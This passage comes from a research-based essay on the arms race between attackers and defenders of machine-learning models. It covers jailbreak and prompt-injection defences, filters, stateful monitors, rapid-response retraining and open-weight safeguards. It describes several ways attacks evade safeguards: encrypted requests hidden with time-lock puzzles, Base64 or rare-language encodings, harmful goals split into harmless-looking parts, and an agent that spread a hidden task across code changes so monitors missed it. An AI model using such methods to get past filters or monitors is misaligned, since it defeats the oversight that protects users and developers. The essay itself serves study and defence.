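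The formula therefore gives an upper bound for an attacker who keeps repeating one method, but not for one who learns from failures, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, only the attackers who could see their earlier attempts won any contests. Attackers can also copy from each other. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, and anyone who reads one of these can start from it. Dependence between attempts slows attackers down, but I know of no test in which it stopped a persistent one.

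### Nothing to train on

An adaptive attacker waits until the model is finished to write an attack, so the defender can't train on it beforehand. If the defender then retrains the model, the attacker can attack the new one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A spam filter's score is a good guide to ordinary mail, but not to messages that spammers have revised until the score drops. The problem isn't limited to learned models, since attackers can fool hand-written rules in the same way, and camouflage and disguises fool people.

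A defender can train a model without the attacker's actual examples if the training examples are similar enough for the model to generalise, and next year's attacks may resemble this year's. The three training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all depended on this similarity. For one of them, StruQ's own evaluation had tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues kept that test, and their reinforcement-learning attacker got the phrase by adding text in front of the data that the model was processing.

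Other results are more encouraging. Image classifiers trained against one kind of limited change also resist similar kinds fairly well, and RETA held up well against adaptive attacks in a small test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists larger-scale adversarial training as one way to lower attack success rates. Broad training can clearly make the attacker search for longer, but it can't give the guarantee that a defender gets when the attacker moves first, because an adaptive attacker looks for inputs outside the training distribution.

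### A failed attack proves little

Anyone can verify a successful attack by rerunning it, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found nothing. Testing could still establish whether a successful attack exists if the tester could try every allowed input or had some shortcut for finding out.

An attacker cannot try every string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and GCG tries 256,000 of them.

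Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of neural network, checking exactly whether any allowed input defeats the network is NP-hard. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With the set of passing units fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can find the worst input. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible sets of passing units. Programs can rule out many of these sets at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

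Ordinary testing can miss errors that are very close to typical inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, which puts its error rate below about one in 7 million at 95% confidence. A version of PGD that moved only along the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

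Certificates are the best answer to this argument, because they prove, without searching for attacks, that none in a stated set can work. They get around NP-hardness by being conservative, so they may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and designers can build networks that are easier to check. But a certificate requires precise definitions of the possible attacks and of an error, and nobody has either for jailbreaks. Developers have to rely on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that red-teaming regularly misses failures before release, so companies have to decide what to do on partial evidence.

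### Errors in many dimensions

The sphere experiment also suggests a reason why second movers find errors so easily. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that if a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. The bound holds for every model, however it arranges its errors. With μ = 1% and n = 500, it comes to 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

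Whichever point on the sphere is chosen as the north pole, in many dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, at a typical height of 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Errors are kept as far as possible from all other points when they form a single cap around the pole. But there is so little surface near the pole that a cap covering 1% of the sphere has to extend down to a height of 0.10. A typical point near the equator is then only about 0.10 from an error.

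Lowering a model's error rate increases the distance to its nearest error only slowly. To double that distance, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on various amounts of data, and the measured distances were all close to the maximum the bound allows.

The theorem assumes data that spread evenly in all directions, but real data such as handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues made a flat cut across the direction in which digits vary most, so that 1% of digits fell on one side and the average distance from a digit to that side was 6.59. An ordinary network they trained misclassified only 0.7% of digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. So geometry alone would allow digit classifiers to be much more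 robust at the same error rate, and adversarial training has already improved robustness without reducing ordinary errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for pictures whose pixel values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures to some class. Then the share of that class's pictures that the classifier either gets wrong already, or gets wrong after a change of at most ε, is at least

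1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the class's pictures cluster, starting at 1 when they are spread evenly over all possible pictures. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.97%. However, ε is a straight-line distance, so the result is of little use for attackers who may change every colour value, but only slightly. For example, if evenly spread pictures are classed by whether a single colour value is above one half, a classifier that checks that value withstands changes of up to 8/255 on about 94% of them.

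Real pictures aren't evenly spread either. If they were, they would look like television static. If a class filled only half of the brightness range for each colour value, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18. Real photographs cluster in far more complicated ways, and nobody knows U for them.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that a large number of dimensions in itself makes classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the change an attacker needs. The image's length, measured as a vector, doubles too, so the larger digits are no easier to attack. Yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of values, with or without adversarial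 training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the photographs, and they call the question in their title ill-posed.

### Robustness takes more examples

A defender may also need much more data to withstand attacks than to do well without them. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 inputs per example, each equal to +1 or −1 depending on the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single labelled example gives the defender a noisy estimate of every sign, and the defender can use these estimates as the weights. The margin on a new example then averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

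These weights are mostly noise, however, and their sizes add up to about 40,700. An attacker who may change each input by 0.5 can lower the margin by half that sum, about 20,350, and the classifier then gets nearly every example wrong. If the defender instead averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the sizes add up to about 15,100. The attack then lowers the margin by about 7,550, and the classifier withstands it more than 99% of the time. Four examples would not have been enough for robustness, although one was enough for ordinary accuracy.

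Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for data of this general kind, every learning method needs extra training examples to resist attack, and the number needed grows with the number of input dimensions. The spheres are another example. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues also tried a network suited to the task, whose boundary depends on 500 coefficients. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million examples, they all did. After training on one million, the network still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 coefficients were outside the range, and each of these causes errors that an attacker could find.

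These assumptions don't hold for photographs either, because their colour values aren't independent signals with random noise. But the prediction fits the results on CIFAR-10, the best of which required hundreds of millions of artificial training images. Extra data takes substantial resources to obtain, but a defender can obtain it, so this argument explains slow progress better than it explains failure.

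### Why a detector doesn't avoid the problem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that recognising and rejecting altered pictures is nearly as hard as labelling them correctly. The paper compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A correctly labels 90% of pictures when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255. Defence B may also reject altered pictures, and it correctly labels or rejects 90% of them when the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. Experts would have doubted the claim for A, because the best comparable result at the time was about 79%. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the computation the defences need.

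Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a genuine picture x, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of x. The following classifier then withstands every change to x of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the picture received. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.

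The search always succeeds because x is within ε/2 of the received picture and the detector accepts x. The label it finds is always correct because any picture within ε/2 of the received one is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector gives no wrong labels inside that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector rejects some genuine pictures.

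The second step is the weak point, because searching all the images near a given one is intractable when the model is a neural network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast robust detector for a task where every robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to use unlimited computation to make classifiers more robust. He adds that more data seemed to be what was missing, and the construction needs no extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues later weakened this answer a little by gaining robustness from more computation as well as more data.

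The theorem is a good test of whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, which none of their designers had mentioned. Later tests broke many of the 14 completely. The theorem's prediction matched closely for certified defences, whose robustness figures are proven. One certified detector had an error rate within 3% of what the theorem's construction gives when applied to the best certified classifier.

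The theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs because it refers to half of the allowed change. Prompts have no agreed measure of distance, so for language models the question becomes whether a separate filter can catch attacks that the model can't.

### Filters weaker than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. The filter is usually much smaller than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) explains that it has to be, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and the developer would then have to make the filter safe.

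If time-lock puzzles exist, filters that run much faster than the model they protect provably can't work in general. For any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, but which no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. The attacker writes these prompts about as quickly as the source produces harmless ones.

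A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver squares a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and therefore that powers of 2 leave the same remainder when their exponents differ by a multiple of 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 4 more than a multiple of 60, so the setter only needs to work out 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody else can find its factors, and enough squarings that solving takes a chosen amount of time, even with many computers.

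The attacker hides such a puzzle in ordinary-looking text. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The attacker replaces these choices with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Encrypted text looks random, so the finished prompts look like any others from that program. The model recovers the choices from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

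No ordinary language model does anything like this, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but they reply that theoretical weaknesses have often turned into real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. A closer parallel already exists in language models. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe attackers who write harmful requests in rare languages or in encodings such as Base64. The model can interpret these requests, but its safeguards were trained mostly on plain English. The theorem rules out a filter that takes little compute and works for every possible model, but it doesn't establish how well filters work on the models people actually use.

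A developer could check the model's answers instead, but Ball and colleagues prove a limit on that too. They assume that whether an answer is harmful depends on something outside the system, such as the real world, that neither the model nor the filter can consult. For any model, they can then construct another that gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from the original's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

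Villa and colleagues object that the proof relies on a hidden channel. The new model embeds a secret message in each answer that only the judge of harm can read, and the answer counts as harmful because of that message. Such a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, so by their definition it already fails without an attacker. They also prove that if one component proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them, the combination is secure as long as each component is secure at its own job. The second component may have to be about as complex as the first, which is close to Ball and colleagues' own conclusion.

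Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example where the harm was leaking a known secret. A filter that searched each answer for the secret prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter only had to look for a short list of strings, whereas a filter on prompts would have to anticipate endless wordings. Even so, a search for exact strings could miss a password that the model spelled backwards, and zero leaks in 15,000 attacks does not prove that no attack would work.

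### What better models could change

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect little progress if research continues as it is. The 2026 version of their paper, *Position*, has the subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They point out that in a decade researchers failed to solve even the problem of small alterations to images, although everyone agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as a mistake, and automated searches found strong attacks. With language models, the attacker may write anything, harm has no formal definition, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Rando and colleagues add that even people have trouble judging whether an attack succeeded, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

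Rando and colleagues also answer several opposing views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of the average attack, but see little improvement against the worst one.

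The 2026 results for Opus 4.8 fit that distinction, since fixed disguises almost never worked on it but the strongest adaptive search sometimes did. But I think "not making any progress" is too strong, because an attacker who has to run a long search is worse off than one who can copy a prompt from a list. Some defences that restrict what an agent may do also kept adaptive attackers' success rates below 10%.

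Better models won't change the retry formula, make a failed attack as informative as a successful one, or overturn Tramèr's theorem. But they can lower the success rate that goes into the formula and leave fewer errors for an attacker to find. The geometric bounds set no minimum error rate, so they stop mattering once errors are rare enough. Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompt filters applies to a filter that is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues recommend avoiding this limit by putting the safety judgement inside the model, although the model then has to withstand the attacks itself.

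Computing after the input arrives may also help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does this performs better than any fixed model with the same training budget. Each question is a point in a long calculation that nobody can speed up by working in parallel, and a correct answer is a point further along. A fixed model can store only as much of the calculation as it did in training. The attacker feeds each of its answers back as the next question until the questions go past what the model stored and it fails. Encryption hides how far along a question is, so the model can't detect the attack. A defender who can compute after seeing the question continues the calculation from there.

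Similarly, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more computation for each answer. However, Gluch and colleagues mention contrary evidence. A 2022 study of image defences that compute on each input found none that improved on fixed ones, and later work found that more computation can make reasoning models less resistant if the attacker can read their reasoning. The extra computation in the proof is also separate from the trained model, so it is only loosely comparable to a language model thinking for longer.

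## When the defender can move again

In their simplest form, the two games end after two moves, but in most deployed systems both sides can keep moving. A mail provider can replace a filter that spammers have beaten, and the spammers can then rewrite their messages again. A company that runs a language model can retrain it, add a filter or close an account. The contest becomes a repeated game, and the defender's success depends on how soon they notice an attack, how fast they can respond, and how much damage the attacker does in the meantime.

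### Reactive and proactive defence

Gilmer and colleagues took the terms "reactive" and "proactive" from Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), which describes both as cycles. In a reactive race, the attacker studies the system and devises an attack. The designers then analyse it and respond, typically by retraining the classifier on the new samples or adding new features. In a proactive race, the designers go through the cycle themselves before release by modelling the likely attacker, simulating attacks, measuring the damage and preparing countermeasures where needed.

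Spam filtering is the oldest example, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts its history. Spammers first misspelled suspicious words and added words common in genuine mail, then in 2005 began putting the message inside an image. Image spam was heavy in 2006 and 2007, and filter designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that read the text in them. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs. Designers moved on to classifiers that used general visual features, and image spam declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

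*"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), an early account of this race, predicts that "it is just a matter of time" before spammers evade any new filter. When Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues added a single word typical of genuine mail to each spam message, the share that a standard filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli expect proactive defence to slow the race, because attackers need more time and skill to find a weakness and designers have to step in less often, but they don't expect it to end the race. In *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (2014), they recommend combining proactive and reactive defence.

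Purely reactive defence can also work better than its reputation suggests. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that a reactive defender can perform within a bounded factor of the best fixed proactive defence, even against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, but has to learn from the whole history of attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. Because the comparison is with the best fixed defence, the guarantee is weak where every fixed defence does badly.

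The two filters from the earlier example illustrate overreacting. Filter 1 catches misspellings, so the spammer sends pictures. The provider switches to filter 2, which catches pictures, so the spammer goes back to misspellings, and the provider goes back to filter 1. The cycle repeats forever if each side responds only to the other's last move.

### How speed decides who leads

How much the provider loses in this cycle depends on how fast it responds. Filter 1 missed 5% of misspelled messages and 80% of pictures, while filter 2 missed 60% and 10%. Suppose the spammer changes tricks once a week and the provider installs the right filter h hours later. Over two weeks, the average share of spam that gets through is

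[80h + 10(168 − h) + 60h + 5(168 − h)] / 336 = 7.5 + 0.37h percent

If the spammer keeps changing tricks, a provider that responds within two hours lets through about 8% of the spam. The spammer would do better to send pictures every week, which gets 10% through, the same loss as when the attacker goes first. Changing tricks is better for the spammer only if the provider takes longer than about seven hours to respond. With a delay of a day, the loss is 16%. If the provider needs more than about 82 hours, the loss exceeds 38%, and the provider would do better to draw a filter at random for each message than to keep responding to the spammer's changes.

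Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, prove a general result of this kind. They divide time into periods in which the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates many times. As the number of fast updates grows, the faster side has time to reach its best reply before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore has to judge each move by the outcome after that reply, as a player who goes first does. If a provider retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, even though the filter was running before they wrote their latest message.

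The theorem assumes that both sides learn reasonably well. The people who respond to the model, for example, must do about as well on average, in the long run, as they would have by sticking with the best single choice. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker who updates faster than the other side "reactive" and a slower one "proactive". These words describe only speed, so a company that retrained every hour on attacks it simulated itself would be reactive in their sense and proactive in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's.

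In strategic classification, people change their data to get a better decision. Loan applicants might open several credit cards to raise their credit scores, for instance. Both sides can gain when the applicants move first. Suppose a lender predicts an outcome from one feature whose true weight is 1, and applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the lender moves first, it expects the full 2 units and gives the feature a weight of only 0.2, so applicants raise their predicted outcome by 0.4. If the applicants move first, they do best to inflate by 1 unit, because the lender then gives the feature a weight of 0.5 and their predicted outcome rises by 0.5. The lender gains too, because its error, apart from unavoidable noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

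This shared benefit doesn't carry over to a zero-sum contest, where the attacker can never gain by leading. Speed still matters there, but only if the faster side can find a good reply in the time available. This often favours the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' automated search often needed only a dozen or so queries, whereas retraining, testing and releasing a new language model takes far longer. Long-run averages also matter less when one success does lasting harm. A provider that blocks a spam campaign after two hours has stopped most of it, but blocking a jailbreak two hours after someone obtained weapon instructions doesn't undo the harm.

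### Retraining on a handful of attacks

A defender can respond faster by retraining only a small filter in front of the model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this against six published jailbreak strategies, giving the defender a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests, and the defender trained the filter on these and ordinary prompts.

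Retraining a guard model worked best of the five methods. After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by more than 99%. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions, such as harmful requests in Morse code when the training examples had used other codes. The success rate of these attacks fell by 93.6%. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the guard trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on all the imitations. The retrained guard refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

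A simpler method used a language model to write text-matching rules. It did nearly as well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones, because a rule that matches the wording of one attack stops working when the wording changes.

These are good results for a defence that needs so few examples, but the test was static. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody searched for new ones against the retrained guard. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might find ways to exploit it. The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks, and Peng and colleagues assume in their experiments that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them. They expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage.

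### Watching sequences of queries

An attacker who can only query a model usually sends many similar inputs and learns from the answers. A stateful defence records past queries and looks for such sequences. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced the idea for image classifiers, argues that this memory gives the defender a new advantage. Its detector compared each image with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if the image was too close to its 50 nearest neighbours.

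Bans weaken the attacker's main advantage, the ability to keep trying. An attacker whose independent attempts each succeed 1% of the time will probably succeed within 300 attempts, but has only about a 10% chance within ten. However, if the defender bans each account after ten attempts, an attacker with 30 accounts can still make 300 attempts.

Blacklight, a later defence, therefore compares each picture with everyone's recent queries and rejects close matches instead of banning accounts. It stores a set of short fingerprints for each picture and deletes them daily. No attack succeeded in its designers' tests, and they calculated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

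Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that the defence's rejections help the attacker. Their attack uses early queries to learn how similar two pictures can be before the defence rejects one, then keeps later queries far enough apart to avoid rejection but close enough to learn where the classifier's answer changes. They added this method to six existing attacks and tested them against four stateful defences, which stayed on throughout. With the best of these attacks, the success rate rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

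The defender could demand larger differences between queries, but would then reject more ordinary users. A security camera, for example, sends one nearly identical picture after another, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that similarity checks may flag them as an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures, so a better measure can't remove the trade-off entirely.

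The same problem applies to monitors for language models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends judging a monitor by the share of attacks it catches at a chosen false alarm rate, because a company can tolerate stopping only a small fraction of harmless traffic. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 would be an attack, so automatic bans would mostly hit innocent users.

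An attacker can also split a harmful goal into parts that look harmless on their own. In an experiment from the benchmark paper, an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply read more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that companies need to monitor batches of interactions as well as single ones.

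Even that may fail if the attacker spreads the parts over accounts that nobody can link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a group that pools the answers it gets with unrelated people who ask the same questions. The visible traffic is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the traffic either misses the group or flags the unrelated people. To do better, the company needs information from outside the conversations, such as proof of who its users are.

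### Models that change while they run

In a 2019 paper, Goodfellow proposed a more radical response to repeated attacks, which is to keep changing the model after release. He argued that any fixed model, even one that answers at random, is a "sitting duck" once the attacker has found a weak point.

He illustrates this with a deliberately simple defence that remembers every input and refuses to answer when one is repeated. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once. If they send 10,000 pictures to his classifier, which has a 2% error rate, they get about 200 wrong answers, instead of the nearly 10,000 they could get by resubmitting one mistake. Randomness alone doesn't prevent repeated attacks, because the attacker can keep resubmitting an input that the random classifier usually gets wrong.

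Goodfellow stressed that the defence isn't practical. A filter that refused repeated inputs would block a genuine email sent to two people, and an attacker could get past it by changing each copy slightly. Someone with a copy of the classifier could also privately find 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies, then submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. He hoped that later designs would change so unpredictably that an attacker who once had the whole model would soon be unable to predict its behaviour. He expected them to need other measures too, such as limits on queries and requests for correct labels when something looks suspicious.

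Other researchers have built image classifiers that adapt to each input, either by cleaning up the picture before classifying it or by adjusting the model's parameters or internal values. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defences. The table gives five of them, labelled by first author. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 8/255, and the last column shows how much longer the defended classifier took to run.

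| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy in the new tests | Underlying model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

Four of the nine defences, including the first three in the table, made an already robust model weaker. Yoon's defence protected an ordinary model, but less than adversarial training does, and it takes much more computation to run.

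The designers' tests had been too weak. Kang's team, for example, ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested the defended model on the resulting pictures. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it can't find a successful alteration, and the underlying model was robust, so most of those pictures were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead altered every picture as harmfully as they could, and the apparent improvement vanished.

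In all nine cases, the rule for adapting was fixed before the attack, so the defender still moved first. An attacker who knows the rule can treat the classifier and its adjustments as one larger model and search for inputs that defeat it. Updates help only if the attacker can't predict them, or if they reflect something the defender has learned since the attacker last examined the defense.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

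Developers can play many rounds in private before release, with one program attacking and another defending. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Adaptive Arms Race* for image classifiers whose attackers see only the final answer. Their attacker used reinforcement learning to tune its search and its ways of avoiding detection together, and their defender used it to decide how to respond to suspicious queries.

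Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed their defence without the weakness that Feng and colleagues had exploited. It can give a misleading answer instead of openly rejecting a query, so the attacker doesn't learn where the limit lies. The defence fully withstood Feng and colleagues' attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues still found that attackers who could learn through interaction got past defences that couldn't. They conclude that a black-box system needs both a robust model and an active defence that keeps adapting.

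Google and OpenAI run programmes of this kind for prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses to train new versions. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work. In 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to its general models with GPT-Red.

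A company has some advantages over outside attackers. It can give its own attacker the model's private reasoning and a lot of computing power, and it can fix a weakness before anyone else finds it. But the model learns to resist only the attacks that the company's attacker discovers, and after release it stays fixed until the next update. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will never be fully solved.

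Outside testers add further rounds of attack and defense. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes finding attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and on Anthropic's safety filters, then helping the companies fix the vulnerabilities. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked across a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

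### Who gains more from extra computing power

If both sides keep automating their moves, the balance may depend on how much each gains from more computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using language models they had turned into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. The largest model had more than 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

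Size alone did not protect models. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times as large as another but easier to attack. Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to the training pool, and on several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds.

They then measured how much computation the attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. For every model size, doubling the training computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If that amount grew with the square root of the training computation, for example, a defender who doubled the training would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much computation. So if both sides doubled their computation, the attacker would have more than it needed.

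Larger models moved the balance towards the defender, because at the same level of training they took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more computation than defending if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation, and it compares growth rates rather than total computation. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a separate search for every email.

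The attacker can also change the type of attack instead of using more compute. Howe and colleagues trained their models against attack text at the end of the prompt. When they moved the text to most of the way through the prompt, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones lost more. When they moved it to the start, no model reliably resisted it. These results don't settle which side would win in a deployed chatbot, because they come from classifiers trained with one method and companies usually combine several defences.

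### Released weights

A company that publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, gives up most of these further moves. It can't monitor private copies or ban the people who run them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, just as a new version of Fawkes does nothing for photographs that a face-recognition company has already downloaded. Attackers can study the model for as long as they like and use methods invented after its release. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until it stops refusing harmful requests.

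Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used a form of adversarial training to try to prepare a model for attackers who fine-tune it. They simulated such attacks and adjusted the original parameters so that harmful skills stayed weak afterwards. The method resisted many of the attacks they tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined it and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack, even a different random order of the training examples, could make a safeguard look much less durable.

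If developers remove dangerous material before training, the model never learns what the attacker wants to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool, so the defence works best against people who don't already have the information and couldn't easily find it.

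Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied the same idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can now download. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Finding and exploiting software flaws probably draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

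## Should a defence be judged by the worst attacker?

If a company can retrain its filters and close accounts, its defence only needs to hold off the attackers it actually faces until the company can respond. Researchers disagree about whether a test should measure that or give the attacker every advantage the threat model allows.

### The case for the strongest attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, because an army can replace a stolen key more easily than a whole system. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models, and assume that the attacker knows a defence's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test shows whether the defence works at all.

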